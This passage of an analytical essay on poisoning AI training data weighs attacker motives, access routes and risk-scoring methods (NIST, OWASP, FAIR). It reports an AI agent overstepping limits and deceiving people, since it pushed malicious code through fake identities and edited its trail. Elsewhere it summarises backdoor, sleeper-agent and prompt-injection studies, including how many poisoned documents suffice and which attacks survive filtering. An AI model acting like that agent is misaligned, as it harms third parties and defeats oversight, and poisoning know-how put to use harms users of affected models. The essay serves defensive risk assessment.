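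The boundary between this and ordinary publicity isn't sharp. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that what the Reddit poisoners do "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on your perspective. He is right that the technique is the same, but secretly posing as satisfied customers is deceptive in a way that most brand campaigns aren't.

### Governments

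People who worry about states "grooming" language models most often cite Russia's Pravda network. Its roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles in a form that suits the programs AI companies use to collect text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, raised the alarm by reporting that chatbots repeated the network's claims.

Banerjee finds the evidence unconvincing. NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, so others can't repeat its test. A preliminary study by other researchers found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot answers. The few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers blame "data voids", gaps in good coverage that poor sources fill by default.

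If models had absorbed Pravda's articles in training, its claims should turn up on well-covered subjects too, and with search switched off. If the problem is data voids, they should turn up mainly when a chatbot searches for something obscure and finds little else. The results look more like the second pattern, which is evidence against a large effect on training. But we can infer little from them about what the network's operators wanted, because someone who fills a data void on purpose is still trying to mislead the people who ask about it.

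Israel's government is involved as well as Russia's. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank's website that published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned reports in two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy research group, found that an advertising firm had built the site. The Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian reported that the aim was to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

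The attempt is well documented, with an unusually clear record of payments, but it is unknown whether it changed any model. A web page that a chatbot looks up can end up in its training data, but looking it up doesn't by itself put it there. The column overstates the risk when it warns that whatever a chatbot takes in from the web becomes part of its training data and stays there.

People also sometimes suspect poisoning on little evidence. In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blogger guesses that an AI-made news site exists to feed China-friendly claims to language models. The blogger points to the site's choice of subjects, such as Taiwan, and its many stories about journalism, which might persuade journalists to link to it. The blogger admits that the theory may be wrong. It rests partly on the claim that 13 words can poison a model, which seems to be the finding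 about retrieved text.

### Insiders and secret loyalties

Public cases of insider attacks are rare. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company described interference with training jobs and did not mention poisoned examples. The case is good evidence that insiders sometimes sabotage models, but not that they poison training data.

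The most alarming insider threat is still hypothetical. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research organisation Forethought considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve the attacker, and then relies on that system to seize power. Forethought presents the piece as a rough note to prompt discussion.

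| Case | Likely motive | Evidence | Training data changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Protest | Attempt | Not shown, but this was the aim |
| Trump rabies hoax | Protest or satire | Demonstrated effect | Probably not, lookup |
| Nightshade and similar tools | Self-defence | Attempt, with effects in experiments | Not shown for a commercial model |
| Hot-dog ranking | Demonstration | Demonstrated effect | Almost certainly not, lookup |
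| DeepSeek-R1 jailbreak | Demonstration, or just sharing jailbreaks | Demonstrated effect | Probably |
| Grok 4 and "!Pliny" | None, if accidental | Demonstrated effect | Probably |
| Peptide posts on Reddit | Money | Attempt | Not shown, aimed at lookup |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Money | Attempt | No, aimed at stored memory |
| Pravda network | State influence | Attempt, with a small effect on answers | No good evidence |
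| Fake think tank | State influence | Attempt | Unknown |
| ByteDance intern | Not established | Confirmed interference, research model only | No sign of it |
| Secret loyalties | Power | Hypothesis | No known case |

None of these cases is a confirmed, deliberate poisoning of a deployed language model's training data that went on to harm its users. The clearly deliberate effects came from content the models looked up, and the most likely effects on training data may have been accidental.

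That's mildly reassuring, but the list is a biased sample. Protesters and people who demonstrate weaknesses want attention, so they publicise what they have done. A spy or a thief with a working backdoor would keep quiet. Banerjee similarly argues that the most successful state sabotage operations are the ones nobody hears about. Counting public cases by motive therefore partly measures how much each group wants publicity.

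### Who might attack next

Banerjee and Aarne instead reason from what each kind of attacker wants and can do. They focus on threats to the most advanced models and to US national security. The table combines their profiles of four actors with the likelihoods they give in the text.

| Actor | Motivation | Skill | Main way in | If caught | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Very high | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions | Most likely |
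| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, grievance | High | Direct access to training systems | Prosecution | Moderate |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged in training | Varies | Direct access to training systems | Retraining or shutdown | Not ranked |
| Terrorist group | Political agenda, military advantage | Moderate | Poisoning public datasets | Military retaliation | Moderate, but less likely than a state to succeed |

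Banerjee and Aarne put states first because of their incentives, resources and history of attacks on other technology, such as the Triton malware that targeted industrial control systems, rather than because of known poisonings. The known state campaigns aim to spread opinions, which Banerjee and Aarne consider fairly easy to detect in a model because the bias shows up whenever someone asks about the subject. The ranking could still be right, since states are the actors whose successes would be missing from the public record.

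Protesters, artists and marketers don't appear in the table, even though they made most of the public attempts. The focus on national security may explain why protesters and artists are missing. Banerjee and Aarne give reasons for leaving out criminals and other financially motivated groups. They argue that compromising a model brings in little money compared with ransomware or stolen data, and takes too much technical skill to be worthwhile. They consider a scheme in which an attacker buys shares and then biases models in favour of them, but find it impractical because nobody can predict how much a biased model will affect real trades, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

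The part of this argument about skill is weak. Banerjee and Aarne also say that terrorist groups with small budgets could manage crude poisoning of public datasets, and they rate those groups as moderately likely to attack. Many criminals, such as ransomware gangs, are at least as capable, so crude poisoning can't be too difficult for them.

Whether the threat can be dismissed therefore depends on what the attacker stands to gain, which differs between ransomware gangs and product sellers. A gang that already knows how to run ransomware has little reason to spend months on a backdoor that may never reach a finished model, and no public case shows one trying. A peptide seller's alternative to poisoning is advertising, and a chatbot that recommends the product is free advertising that customers may trust more than paid ads. The Reddit posts took almost no skill and probably carried little risk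 of prosecution.

To be fair to Banerjee and Aarne, they are writing about changes to the model itself, while the known commercial campaigns mostly target what chatbots look up. But a post that a marketer writes for this year's chatbot to look up could end up in next year's training set, even if the marketer never thought about that. Ford told AdNews that AI companies value Reddit as a source of human writing to train on and will tolerate some poison to get it. A risk assessment should probably list criminals and sellers separately, rating a deliberate backdoor from criminals as unlikely and crude promotional material from sellers as likely.

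### AI systems as authors

The third row of the table, misaligned AI, sounds the most speculative, and nobody has reported a case. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend and tampers with its successor's training to pass them on. Such a model would have opportunities to do this, because AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research.

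A related incident happened in July 2026, but it targeted software instead of training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

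In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

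Companies train coding models on public code. If the maintainer had accepted the submission, it might have ended up in a training set. The agent would then have written insecure training data while working on an unrelated task. Under the strict definition, this wouldn't be poisoning, because nobody would have meant to change a model.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to finish its assigned task, which was legitimate. This motive doesn't fit the profile in the actor table, where the AI has a goal of its own that conflicts with its developers' goals. Here the people in charge had chosen the goal, and the problem was how the agent pursued it.

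The model's intent is harder to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, so the attack would be harmless, but its justifications for believing they were simulated were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but less often.

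When a model behaves badly and its reasoning mentions a simulation, an investigator shouldn't treat that stated reason as the motive. It may be an excuse, as most people would suspect if a person behaved this way. Or the model's written reasoning might be a poor guide to whatever produces its actions, in which case there's no hidden sincere belief to uncover. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence despite the mention of a simulation.

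It may be more useful to ask which conditions make the behaviour more or less common. In its first report, AISI suspects that very hard tasks push agents towards rule-breaking. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in others the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules, so frustration can't fully explain the behaviour. Researchers can investigate this by changing one condition and rerunning the test, which they can't do with a human attacker. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* includes an evaluation with 100 different simulated scenarios. For an AI author, "motive" could mean the pattern these tests reveal, which may be easier to establish than a human attacker's reasons.

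### Is poisoning civil disobedience?

Some people who poison data believe they are justified in doing it. Tanner and colleagues set out the argument, which starts from the claim that AI companies, with government approval, use people's work and personal data in ways that threaten their privacy, copyright and jobs. Philosophers have long accepted that breaking the law can be justifiable when legal practices cause serious injustice, and John Rawls called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". Workers have also used sabotage in labour disputes, as when hotel staff put salt in the sugar bowls. On this view, data poisoning could be a modern version of such sabotage.

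Rawls's account of civil disobedience is hard to use in defense of Poison Fountain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defines civil disobedience as a public and nonviolent act, and he expects the people who do it to accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks, whom Tanner and colleagues also mention, kept her seat on the bus in full view, and the police arrested her. Poison Fountain's members are anonymous and describe their project as a weapon. They could still be right, since people who hid escaped slaves also broke the law in secret, but they need a different justification from the one Rawls offers.

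The more serious objection, which Tanner and colleagues raise themselves, is that poisoning harms bystanders. People trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could add to the harms the protesters oppose. Eric Hal Schwartz makes a similar complaint in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, pointing out that chatbots already repeat plenty of nonsense with confidence.

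A protester could reply that strikes hurt bystanders too. A rail strike strands passengers, yet few people think every rail strike is wrong. But passengers know the trains aren't running and can make other plans, while someone using a poisoned model usually doesn't know it has been poisoned.

Some people poison training data in the hope that users will stop relying on models that keep making mistakes, which only works if users notice the mistakes. Someone who asks for a picture of a car and gets a cow will notice, but someone who gets code with a subtle logic error may put it into a hospital's booking system. Poison Fountain distributes buggy code, so it could hurt users without persuading them of anything. Nightshade is easier to justify because its effects are visible and a company can avoid the damage by not scraping the pictures.

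### Blame and danger

How much blame an author deserves is separate from how dangerous the poison is. Blame depends on the author's intent, knowledge and reasons, while danger depends on what the model does as a result and who relies on it. The programming course whose homework teaches a model to leave out permission checks has done nothing very wrong, but the model's code is as insecure as it would be if an attacker had written the homework. If a company's filters catch all of a spy's poisoned files, the spy still deserves plenty of blame but has endangered nobody.

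It isn't clear that blame applies to AI authors at all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct of Mythos 5 "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that implies blame. Some of the responsibility surely belongs to people, including those who trained the model and those who gave it open internet access. The maintainer who received the malicious code was able to refuse it without settling who was to blame.

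Sympathy for an attacker can distort a risk estimate, because the cases here suggest that people with unselfish motives don't reliably do less damage. A peptide seller wants chatbots to recommend peptides and has no reason to make them worse at anything else. Poison Fountain's members, who believe they are protecting humanity, want to damage AI systems as widely as they can.

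## What capability and access change

Anyone can put text on the web, but the author of a poisoned page doesn't decide whether a company trains on it. A program called a crawler has to download the page. Other software then extracts the plain text, discards pages that look like junk, and sometimes rewrites what remains. After the model trains on the result, the company usually trains it further on more carefully chosen data. The poison can fail at any of these stages, however motivated its author is.

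An attacker with access to a later stage can skip the earlier ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, which separates an attacker's position from their goal. Position is probably the most important of the four for data poisoning.

### From a comment section to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempt to place poisoned text on a web page gets that text into a final training set. The attacker they model has no inside knowledge and posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several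 open training sets. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, one of those training sets.

The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 pages, of which 3.4% had a comment section. The second is the share of comments that remained after the software removed menus and other clutter. The third combines three filters. Simple rules about things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that remained.

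The result is about 0.13%, or one in 750 pages tried. On pages with a comment section, about one comment in 25 gets through. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the product of the three factors, but the gap is small compared with the other uncertainties. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and AI companies' crawlers may work differently. Some websites also block automated comments in ways that aren't visible in a stored page, so 3.4% may be too high.

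Attacker skill made little difference to whether poisoned comments passed the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly. This is probably because the filters judge a whole page, most of which the attacker didn't write. Ordinary comments didn't pass much more often than poisoned ones (7.2% compared with 5.5%).

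Money doesn't always help an attacker either. Advertisers pay to put their own words on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advert slots in the Common Crawl pages. Most slots were empty because the advert loads only when a browser opens the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared inside separate frames, whose text isn't in the page itself. Only 5.6% of the slots held readable text, and advertisers had written none of it. Advertising networks isolate adverts for their own reasons, but doing so also protects training data.

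### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data. That would make large models very hard to poison, since 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

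The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models got proportionally more data, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as a standard run of the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The payload was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

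The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by over 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

A second experiment tested a different payload, intended to make an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

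The study doesn't demonstrate a complete attack, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, nor did they test complex payloads, such as an agent that acts harmfully in particular situations. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, notes that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety rules than to produce gibberish. So the study doesn't establish how many documents the test case, with its missing permission check, would need. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by 2026 standards.

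Two hundred and fifty tampered documents were enough to make fairly small language models write gibberish, provided that all 250 were in the training set. In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a feature for the news site ITPro, Anand (2026) describes this less accurately, writing that it takes "no more than 250 tampered documents" to open a backdoor in a large language model.

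Getting poisoned data into the training set is the hard part for an outsider. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their data included, not by how many documents they could write. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

### How many attempts an outsider needs

At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training set takes roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). At the 0.15% given in the introduction, it would take about 170,000. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily make this many attempts, and they are probably right about the volume.

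An "attempt" here means trying a page, and most pages have no comment section. Only about 6,300 of the attempts would end with a posted comment, which makes the attack look easier. However, many comment sections require an account. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without one. An attacker without accounts would have to try around 820,000 pages.

Making more attempts doesn't always help an attacker, because the failures aren't independent. If a developer removes all comments before training, a defence Graf and colleagues suggest, every comment's inclusion probability drops to zero. The 0.13% is an average for one set of filters. An attacker who doesn't know which filters a developer uses can't be sure that a million comments will work any better than a thousand.

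It's also misleading to combine the two studies as if they described one attack. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, many times longer than a typical comment, and they contained gibberish, which is much less likely to survive if the developer rewrites the data.

### Rewriting removes some aims and keeps others

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison. For each kind, they took at least 250 poisoned pages that had already passed the filters and asked a model to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

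The last column of the table uses the product of the survival rate and the inclusion probability to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to try to get 250 surviving documents. The target of 250 is only for comparison, since Souly and colleagues established it for gibberish and not for the other three.

| Poison | What has to survive | Survival | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | About 285,000 |
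| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | About 2.8 million |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% | About 15 million |
| Repetition of the user's request after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% | About 19 million |

Rewriting keeps the meaning of a text and discards oddities. A persuasive claim depends only on its meaning, so about two-thirds of the claims survived. A backdoor usually depends on an oddity, so although 70% of the harmful answers in the second row survived, the trigger was usually gone and the attacker could not control when the answers appeared.

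An attacker's aim affects the chance of success, even when the access is the same. A propagandist or a peptide seller wants the model to repeat normal-sounding prose, whereas someone planting a backdoor has to get a rare string past software that cleans up unusual text. In the test case, rewriting might well remove the rare string from the requests, although Graf and colleagues tested web pages, not collections of code.

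### Later training weakens persuasion

A persuasive claim that gets into the training set still has to affect the finished model. To test whether such claims do, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model trained without the passages did so a little over 50% of the time.

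Poison that made up 0.1% of the training tokens raised the score by about 19 points in both the smallest and the largest model. After further training on clean conversations and safety examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in the largest model was 2.6 points, compared with 2.3 points when it was trained with a hundredth as much poison. The amount of poison hardly mattered by then, so the shift may be mostly noise.

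The results from before the later training fit Souly and colleagues' finding fairly well. The training sets grew with the models, so the same percentage meant more poison for a larger model, but some models of different sizes saw similar amounts and can be compared. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 shifted a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points. Another pair fits less well, with 600,000 tokens shifting a small model by 16 points and 520,000 shifting the largest by 11.2.

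This makes persuasion through comments look laborious. Even the lowest dose given to the largest model, about 520,000 tokens, equals roughly 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. At their inclusion probability, an attacker would have to try to place comments on nearly 8 million pages, and the effect almost disappeared after later training.

It isn't clear that backdoors fade in the same way. In Souly and colleagues' German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But they also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though the researchers hadn't planted those backdoors during the first stage of training. One possible reason for any difference is that ordinary text contains many opinions about Boeing and Airbus, which compete with the poison, but hardly anything about a rare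 trigger. If so, outsiders face a trade-off, because the poison most likely to survive rewriting may also be the least likely to survive later training.

### Suppliers and insiders

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs in Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and more specialised datasets, "arguably more accessible" to attackers. This is true only for some attackers. A stranger with a website has little chance of reaching a dataset that a company writes itself or buys from a contractor. The contractor's staff can reach it easily and can add each document without the 750 or so attempts that an outsider would need.

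Attackers may not need many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is more dangerous than one that makes it produce gibberish. The researchers note that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but that how practical this would be is less well studied.

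*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of access an attacker could have to the training of AI agents, which carry out tasks using websites and software tools. Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent at work. The attacker wanted the trained agent to send a user's confidential information to the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared.

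- A data supplier gives the developer recordings in which an agent sees the trigger and leaks the information.
- A model supplier publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- An outsider hides instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys them, and the developer trains the new agent on the recording.

All three attacks worked, and a small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make agents leak information more than 80% of the time. None of the attackers needed to see the model's weights or training details. They did need to know what actions the agent could take and how those actions were formatted, but this information is often public.

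The third case combines indirect prompt injection with data poisoning. An injection's effect normally ends when the agent leaves the page, but here the developer saves the agent's mistake and trains another model on it. This lets an outsider influence late-stage training data without bribing or hacking anyone.

How often this would work outside the laboratory is less certain. Boisvert and colleagues set the share of poisoned recordings at 5% in a customer-service test (200 of 4,000) and 2.3% in a web-browsing test. These percentages do not estimate how often a teacher would come across a hostile page on the real web, so the third route still lacks an inclusion probability like the one Graf and colleagues calculated for comments.

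An attacker who can edit the finished model doesn't need to poison data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units in a network, could plant a backdoor in a capable agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the technique requires no retraining and makes the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits, so this backdoor is easier to find than the theoretical ones of Goldwasser and colleagues. According to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, the company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

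Two days after publishing that research, Microsoft published *Trained to betray*, which covers the risk from suppliers of data and models. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. For a coding agent, remote code execution is a much more serious payload than a biased opinion about aeroplanes.

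Attackers have compromised software that AI developers rely on. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building agents appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They stole login credentials for cloud services and for tools that build software. "Poisoned" here refers to the software, not to training data. But stolen credentials might give an outside attacker access to the storage where a company keeps its training data.

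### Some targets are much harder than others

Access and skill may still not be enough if the attacker needs to change one particular answer. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study attacks that need no trigger to make an image classifier mislabel a single chosen picture. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each mislabeled as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. They altered 1% of the training images and ran each attack eight times.

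The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to that average. About 59% of the attacks worked every time, and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which pictures would be hard to poison. They trained clean models from 100 random starting points for 40 rounds each and counted how often the models classified each picture correctly during training. Poisoning succeeded 93.83% of the time on average for pictures that the models often got wrong. For pictures that the models nearly always got right, the rate was as low as 47.28% for some target classes.

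They also measured how far a clean model is from giving the attacker's answer:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y}

Here x is the picture, w is the clean model's weights, y is the label the attacker wants, and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. The distance δ is the size of the smallest single step in that direction that makes the model label x as y. A larger δ means a harder target, and a defender can calculate δ without carrying out an attack.

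These numbers are for a very capable attacker, who knows the clean training data, the model's design and how the company will train it. Attacks that rely on a substitute model do much worse. The experiments also leave out backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger, so they provide little evidence about the test case.

Motive can limit an attacker's choice of target. A vandal who wants any picture mislabelled can choose an easy one, but someone who needs a security camera to misidentify a specific person has to attack that target, however difficult it is. An average success rate may therefore overstate the danger from attackers with a specific aim, unless the analyst knows that their target is easy.

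### When a strong motive buys access

Motive and capability are linked because gaining access takes time and money and carries risk, and strongly motivated attackers will accept more of all three. A state service could recruit an employee, set up a company that sells training data, or spend a year earning a contractor's trust. It also has reasons to avoid the easier route of posting comments in bulk, since someone might notice hundreds of thousands of attempts. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers partly because of such resources.

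The link is weaker for people without such resources. Members of Poison Fountain may believe that humanity's survival is at stake, but crawlers and filters process their pages like anyone else's. If they do work for AI companies, their jobs would give them far more power to poison models than their conviction does.

Access can also come before motive. A company gives its engineers and contractors access to training data because they need it for their work. If one of them later develops a grievance, that person already has the capability to poison the data.

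For this reason, it makes sense to assess access before motive. A company can list the people and suppliers able to change its training data and check that list against contracts and system permissions, but it can't list everyone who might want to change the data. Motive is useful afterwards, for judging who might pay to move from one row of the table below to another.

| Access | Who could have it | Payloads that look feasible | Main obstacle or uncertainty |
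|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts on web pages | Anyone with money | None found | The advertiser's text doesn't reach the training data |
| Comments on other people's pages | Almost anyone | Persuasive claims, though with little effect after later training in the larger models tested | About one in 750 attempts succeeds, and developers can remove comments |
| Documents already in the first-stage training set | Authors whose pages pass the filters | Gibberish or a change of language after a trigger | Getting included, rewriting, and later training |
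| Pages or tools that a teacher agent uses | Website owners, tool makers | Leaking user data after a trigger | The teacher has to find the page and obey it |
| Fine-tuning data | Employees, contractors, data suppliers | Harmful answers or leaked user data after a trigger | Getting hired or chosen as a supplier |
| A base model that others build on | Model suppliers | Leaking user data after a trigger, even after clean fine-tuning | Developers have to choose that model |
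| The finished model's weights | Insiders, hackers | Running an attacker's command after a trigger, without poisoned data | Getting in, and tools that detect edited weights |

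## How risk methods turn motive into a score

A company that knows who can reach its training data still has to compare poisoning with its other risks. Companies often use a published scoring method for this. Some methods score the attacker's motive and others don't consider the attacker at all, so the same poisoned files can be a high risk under one method and a low risk under another.

### NIST's three scales

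NIST's risk guide, *Special Publication 800-30*, has a scale for each of the three characteristics it uses to judge how likely an adversary is to start an attack. Each level is worth between 0 and 10 points. The table shortens NIST's descriptions.

| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10) | Very sophisticated and well resourced, can keep up many coordinated attacks | Wants to destroy or severely impede a core function, and hides only as far as that requires | Studies one organisation persistently, including its staff, suppliers or partners |
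| High (8) | Sophisticated, with significant resources | Wants to impede critical parts of a function, now or later, and is very concerned about detection | Studies one organisation persistently, including key staff |
| Moderate (5) | Moderate skill and resources | Wants to take or change specific sensitive information, or disrupt systems, and is concerned about detection | Uses public information to pick specific high-value organisations |
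| Low (2) | Limited | Wants sensitive information or disruption, and doesn't care about detection | Looks for easy targets within a class of organisations |
| Very low (0) | Very limited | Wants to disrupt or deface, and doesn't care about detection | May have no particular target |

The intent column combines how much damage the adversary wants to do with how much the adversary minds getting caught, but leaves out why the adversary is attacking. The two often go together in conventional hacking, but not always in data poisoning. Poison Fountain's members want to damage AI systems as widely as they can, which belongs near the top of the scale, but they also advertise the project, which belongs near the bottom. A researcher who plants a harmless test doesn't fit any level, because even the lowest describes someone who wants to disrupt or deface.

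NIST gives no formula for turning the three levels into a likelihood that the attack will start, but it does say to expect no attack when adversaries know they lack the capability, don't expect to achieve their aims, or aren't targeting the organisation. The targeting condition poorly fits poison on the public web, because someone who publishes buggy code for any crawler to collect may never have heard of the company that trains on it.

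The assessor then combines the likelihood that the attack starts with the likelihood that it causes harm. NIST provides an example table for this, but organisations can instead use the higher of the two levels, the lower, either one alone, or a weighted average, as long as they state their rule. For example, if an assessor thinks protesters are highly likely to try poisoning but unlikely to do any harm, the overall likelihood is high using the higher level, low using the lower, and moderate using NIST's example table.

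NIST rates accidents on a separate scale, based on frequency. An error that happens one to ten times a year is moderate, and one that happens less than once in ten years is very low. A company could place the programming course's homework on this scale by counting how often similar data has accidentally ended up in its training sets. The levels for adversaries run from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain" and are not tied to counts of events. NIST notes that its "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign using evidence, experience and judgement, not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

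### OWASP's average

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, scores motive as one of eight factors. Its method rates each factor from 0 to 9 and averages the ratings to get a likelihood. Four factors describe the group that might attack: its skill, its motive, the opportunity it needs, and its size. The other four describe the weakness: how easily the group could find it, how easily they could exploit it, how widely known it is, and whether the company would detect an attack. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

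For motive, OWASP asks how motivated the group is and offers three scores: 1 for "low or no reward", 4 for "possible reward" and 9 for "high reward". The score therefore measures how much the attacker stands to gain, whatever the gain is. This works for thieves, but protesters are harder to score. A protester who thinks humanity is at stake is extremely motivated but may not expect a reward, so an analyst could defend either a 1 or a 9.

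OWASP's scoring is less strict than it looks. Its worked example gives motive a 2, which isn't one of the options, and three of the other seven scores aren't on their lists either. OWASP does encourage users to change the options and weights to suit their business.

The skill score has caused more trouble than the motive score. OWASP now opens the page with a disclaimer about years of debate over the skill score, recommends other methods, including NIST's, and refuses further edits on the subject. A comment on OWASP's *Talk:How to value the real risk* gives the example of an attack so easy that a baby could carry it out with one click. Scoring the baby's skill as 1 lowers the likelihood score, although an attack that needs no skill is more likely. Similarly, the peptide sellers' posts on Reddit needed almost no skill, which lowers the sellers' average score even though it is one reason to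 expect more posts.

When several groups could attack, OWASP advises scoring the worst one, so the analyst doesn't need to guess who the attacker will be. But a company that always includes a state service among its possible attackers will give motive a 9 every time, and the factor stops distinguishing between risks. The rule also ignores how many groups there are. If four independent groups each have a 10% chance of poisoning the data this year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, but the chance for the worst single group is only 10%.

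OWASP's best-known ranking lists the ten most serious risks to web applications. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) warns that the ranking ignores the likelihood of the threat agent, which could significantly affect the chance of an attack. The omission makes sense for a list meant for everyone, since different organisations face different attackers.

### FAIR's multiplication

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) works with frequencies and probabilities instead of points. From the definitions in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the standard that sets out FAIR's terms:

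attempts per year = contact frequency × probability of action

losses per year = attempts per year × vulnerability

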